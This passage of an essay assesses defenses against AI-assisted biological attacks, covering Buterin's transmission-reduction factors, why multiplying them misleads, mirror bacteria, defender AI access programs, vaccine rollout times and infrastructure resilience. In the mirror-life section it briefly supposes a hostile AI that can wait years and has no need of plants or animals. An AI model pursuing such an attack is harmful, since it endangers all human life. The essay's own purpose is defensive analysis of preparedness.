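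Buterin's factor of 1.5 for immune measures has the least support. He means general ways of strengthening people's defenses that would work before anyone had designed a vaccine for the particular disease. One candidate was BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine that scientists hoped might also prime the immune system against other infections. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Laure Pittet and colleagues tested it on almost 4,000 health workers. Within six months, 14.7 percent of those who got BCG had symptomatic Covid-19, compared with 12.3 percent of those who got a placebo.

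Other methods, such as nasal sprays, may do better than an injection in the arm. But Buterin's conclusion about measles depends on this factor. Without it, the other two together reduce transmission 12-fold, so at an R0 of 15 each case would still infect 1.25 people.

### What multiplying the factors assumes

Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever infections the others leave. This is often false because two measures may prevent the same infections. Suppose an infected person would infect ten others, five at home and five elsewhere. Clean air outside the home prevents three-quarters of the infections elsewhere, which reduces the total by a factor of 1.6. Isolation at home prevents all the infections elsewhere, which reduces the total by a factor of 2. Using both measures still leaves the five infections at home, because isolation already prevents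 the ones that clean air would have stopped. Multiplying the factors gives 3.2, which would leave only about three infections.

One measure can also make another more effective. For example, someone who breathes in fewer viruses may be more likely to fight off the infection. Nobody appears to have tested all three of Buterin's measures together, so we don't know which effect is larger.

The calculation also assumes that everyone uses everything. If all three measures work as well as Buterin hopes but one infection in ten happens where none of them applies, measles spreads at

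15 × (0.1 + 0.9 / 18) = 2.25

infections per case. A small unprotected minority is enough to keep the disease going. Trailing-edge organizations cause a similar problem in software, but a neglected hospital server mostly endangers its own hospital, while an epidemic in an unprotected district sends infected people everywhere else.

These objections are about coverage, not the defender's AI. Filters and lamps already exist, and a city whose AI is two years out of date can install as many as a city with the newest AI. If Buterin's factors are roughly right, filters and lamps are among the better examples of protections that a defender with worse AI could rely on.

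### Mirror life

Mirror life is the hardest case for this kind of protection. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Amodei explains that enzymes work only on molecules of a certain shape. If none of the enzymes that break down living matter could digest mirror bacteria, the bacteria might spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

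No one has made a mirror bacterium. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against trying, and the report accompanying their letter concluded that one could plausibly be made within "the next one to few decades." Amodei notes a lot of scientific uncertainty about both making mirror life and its effects. He thinks an AI far more capable than today's might find out how to make it much sooner, and might help someone do it. So the strength of the attacker's AI matters here in a way it doesn't for copying an existing virus.

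Filters sort by size, so they would still catch mirror bacteria, and ultraviolet light would damage mirror DNA as it damages ordinary DNA. But the reproduction number is no longer a good measure of danger when a pathogen can multiply and persist in soil and water without infecting anyone, which Patel and colleagues call a "saturating" scenario. People might be safe only indoors, and clean air in cities wouldn't protect crops or forests.

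Buterin answers that mirror life couldn't bring a sudden victory. He is probably right about an attacker who needs to win before people can respond, but this is less reassuring about an AI that can wait for years and doesn't need plants or animals. The safest course is for nobody to make a mirror bacterium, which takes agreements among scientists and some way of enforcing them. That is closer to stopping attackers (what Buterin calls hunting wolves) than to protecting potential victims (armoring sheep).

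### Programs in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have started to give defenders in biology early access to strong models, as they did in software. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September. OpenAI also offers free access to developers it trusts who are building defenses, and gives access to selected government partners in the United States and allied countries, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

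The program's first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is working on ways to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does. This might catch designs that don't resemble any known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is looking for possible medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to be able to develop one within 100 days of a new threat.

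All of this is useful, but it is mostly research and planning. OpenAI lists measures other than drugs, such as ways of reducing transmission, among the projects it would support, but the announcement sets no target for how many people or buildings the program should protect. As with Project Glasswing, the defenders have the stronger AI, so the program doesn't show what defenders without it could do.

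Pilots of the physical measures are small; the Australian lamp trial, for example, covered four nursing homes. A British sequencing program that began at one London hospital trust aims to identify the cause of a severe respiratory infection within six hours, whatever the pathogen. In November 2024 the government announced that it would expand the program to as many as 30 National Health Service sites. This is the kind of detection Buterin wants, but it covers only people who are already seriously ill.

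### How long a rollout takes

The Covid-19 vaccines are the fastest large rollout of a new medical defense on record. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first fully tested vaccine to be approved was Pfizer and BioNTech's, which Britain authorized on December 2, 326 days after the genome was published. According to aghuff's blog post *The Defender's Advantage*, CEPI wants to cut that time to 100 days.

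After approval, the vaccines still had to be distributed. About half of the world's people had received at least one dose by early November 2021, 22 months after the virus's genome was published. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths.

Design took two days of this time, and trials, factories and clinics took almost all the rest. This is encouraging for a defender whose AI is six months or a year behind, because older AI could probably have done the design too. But even the best AI would not be enough for a defender without factories. aghuff argues that a vaccine ready in 100 days could be decisive against a stable pathogen but much less so against one that keeps changing, as influenza does. An attacker with better AI would presumably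 try to make a pathogen that keeps changing.

Clean water is a closer parallel to clean air, because it also protects people without anyone having to identify the germ. American cities began filtering and chlorinating their water on a large scale early in the twentieth century, but it took until the 1930s for typhoid to nearly disappear from them. The work took decades even though the technology was simple and the disease was killing people every year.

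To illustrate the timing model with invented numbers, suppose that cleaning the air in a country's buildings takes ten years and that an attacker needs two years to prepare a pathogen. To finish first, the defender has to start more than eight years before the attacker. If defenders wait for AI to design the equipment and their AI is six months behind the leading AI, they finish first only if the attacker starts more than eight and a half years after the leading AI could design it. Davidson's argument that slow construction also delays the attacker is weak here, because a pathogen makes its own copies.

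### Power, water and hospitals

Infrastructure also has to keep working during an attack, and many of the people responsible for security doubt that it would. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) draws on an autumn 2024 survey of 409 people from 57 countries, of whom 321 remained after the organizers checked their qualifications. In Europe and North America, 15 percent of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36 percent in Africa and 42 percent in Latin America.

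Public bodies were in the worst position. Among public-sector respondents, 38 percent said their organization's resilience was insufficient, compared with 10 percent at medium-to-large private companies. Of public organizations, 49 percent lacked the skilled staff they needed. The next edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), reports that 31 percent of all respondents had low confidence in their country's response and that confidence was still falling.

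The survey measures opinion, not performance. Respondents in Europe may be overconfident, and those in Latin America may simply have seen more attacks. Asking which hospitals could run for a week without their computers, and then testing a few, would better measure how prepared they are.

Repairing physical damage takes much longer than restoring software. The electric grid depends on large transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported that the average wait for a transformer had grown from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120, and that the largest ones took between 80 and 210 weeks. A utility that orders a replacement after an attack could therefore wait up to about four years. A utility with a spare needs only to move and connect it, whether a person or a superhuman AI destroyed the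 original.
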